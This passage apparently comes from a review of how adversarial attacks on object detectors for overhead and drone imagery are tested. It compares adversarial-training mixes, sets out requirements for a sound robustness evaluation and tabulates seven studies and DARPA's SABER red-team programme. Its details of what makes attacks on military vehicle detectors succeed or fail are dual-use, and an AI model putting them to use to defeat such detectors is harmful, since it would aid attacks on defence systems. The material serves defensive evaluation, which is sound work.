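| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
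| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The mix of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD gave the best balance. It scored 11.3 points higher against EBAD than OSFD alone and only half a point lower on clean images. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since one disturbs boxes and classes while the other targets classes. Adding clean images helped little. When they made up three quarters of the CAA training set, clean mAP rose by about 2 points, but mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

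These scores are far higher than the 19% to 32% that adversarially trained Faster R-CNNs reached on VOC under PGD, but the tests are not equivalent. Winter and colleagues don't describe making new attacks against the retrained detectors. The detector trained on OSFD also scored slightly higher under the mild version of CAA than on clean images (73.9% against 73.5%), which should not happen if the attack was aimed at that detector. The results therefore show which mix protects best against known attacks, but an adaptive attacker might reverse the ranking.

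### What a sound test needs

The tester should use an adaptive attack and try several step sizes, because one unsuitable step size made RobustDet look strong. Adding more steps should not change the result much, and a very large perturbation budget should bring accuracy close to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

Restarts matter because an attack can get stuck. If one run from a random starting point hides a particular car 30% of the time, and runs are independent, at least one of five runs will hide it 83% of the time. A tester who wants the worst case should keep the most damaging run for each image.

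Attacking a detector's classification and bounding-box outputs separately shows which part of the detector is weak, but testers should also attack both together. For overhead imagery, they also need an attack that makes the detector miss objects and one that makes it detect objects that aren't there. Testers should report misses and false alarms at the operator's confidence threshold, alongside mAP. They should also break down the results by object size, because good scores on airliners could hide the fact that the detector missed every car.

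A robustness test should alter the full scene before cutting it into tiles, running the detector and merging the boxes. With the overlapping 1,024-pixel tiles that Ding and colleagues used, about 43% of a scene's pixels appear in more than one tile. A tester who attacks each tile separately might brighten a pixel in one tile and darken the same pixel in another, which an attacker who edits the original file cannot do.

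Resizing an attacked image can greatly weaken the attack. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG, an attack on transformer detectors, left DETR with 13.2% mAP at the size used for the attack but 66.6% after they returned the image to its original size. An attack can also be much less effective against another implementation of the same detector. TOG reduced the YOLOv3 implementation it targeted to 1.9% mAP but left another at 59.5%.

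Developers should measure clean accuracy on the complete defended system, using images hard enough to reveal any loss caused by the defense. They should also train the detector more than once, repeat the attack, and report the spread of results. The number of objects in the test also limits precision. With 407 aircraft, as in Guo's test, a miss rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way if each aircraft is treated as independent. Aircraft in the same image usually aren't independent, so the true margin is usually wider.

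The table applies the parts of this protocol that are easiest to compare to seven overhead studies.

| Study | Attack designed against the defence | Search for a stronger attack | Clean accuracy | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Fang and colleagues | apparently | 20 steps, step size not stated | yes | ships, aircraft, cars and DIOR |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | several patch sizes and shapes | yes | 1,000 xView images |
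| Cascade defence | no | some blurred patches | only without the cleaning step | 100 images of tanks |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | five changes to the attack | yes | 63 images of one street, a car park and model cars |
| Armory, xView | probably | two attacks, three patch sizes | yes | 100 images |
| Du and colleagues | no defence tested | roof patches and ground strips | yes | three cars at two sites |
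| Hartnett and colleagues | no defence tested | one method | yes, very low for some models | one Jeep in 22 drone sequences |

Wang and colleagues searched hardest for a stronger attack, while Liu and colleagues used more varied images. The main results in all seven studies either average over objects of every size or cover only one or two kinds of vehicle, so they cannot show whether a defence protects small objects as well as large ones.

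### Official testing since 2025

DARPA has moved from testing models to testing whole military systems. Its *SABER* describes a programme to build a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles as an enemy might. It states that attacks on AI have not been demonstrated in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, DARPA's SABER programme was to last about two years. After four months of planning, the team would spend nine months on exercises with ground vehicles and then repeat them with drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives a minimum of seven days for each exercise. The attackers may also target sensors and data links, which digital benchmarks usually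 leave out.

Contracts show that this work is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the exercises yet.

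Winter's benchmark, which the European Defence Fund supported through the FaRADAI project, is one of the few published results from recent official funding.

Testers can also use HEART, a software library with tutorials for defence staff. Its *DoD Tutorial* demonstrates JPEG compression on a drone-image detector, at a quality setting of 25 out of 100. *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* applies PGD to VisDrone images and warns that the underlying model can still be vulnerable. In Armory's overhead results, compression also made the detector miss far more objects even without an attack.
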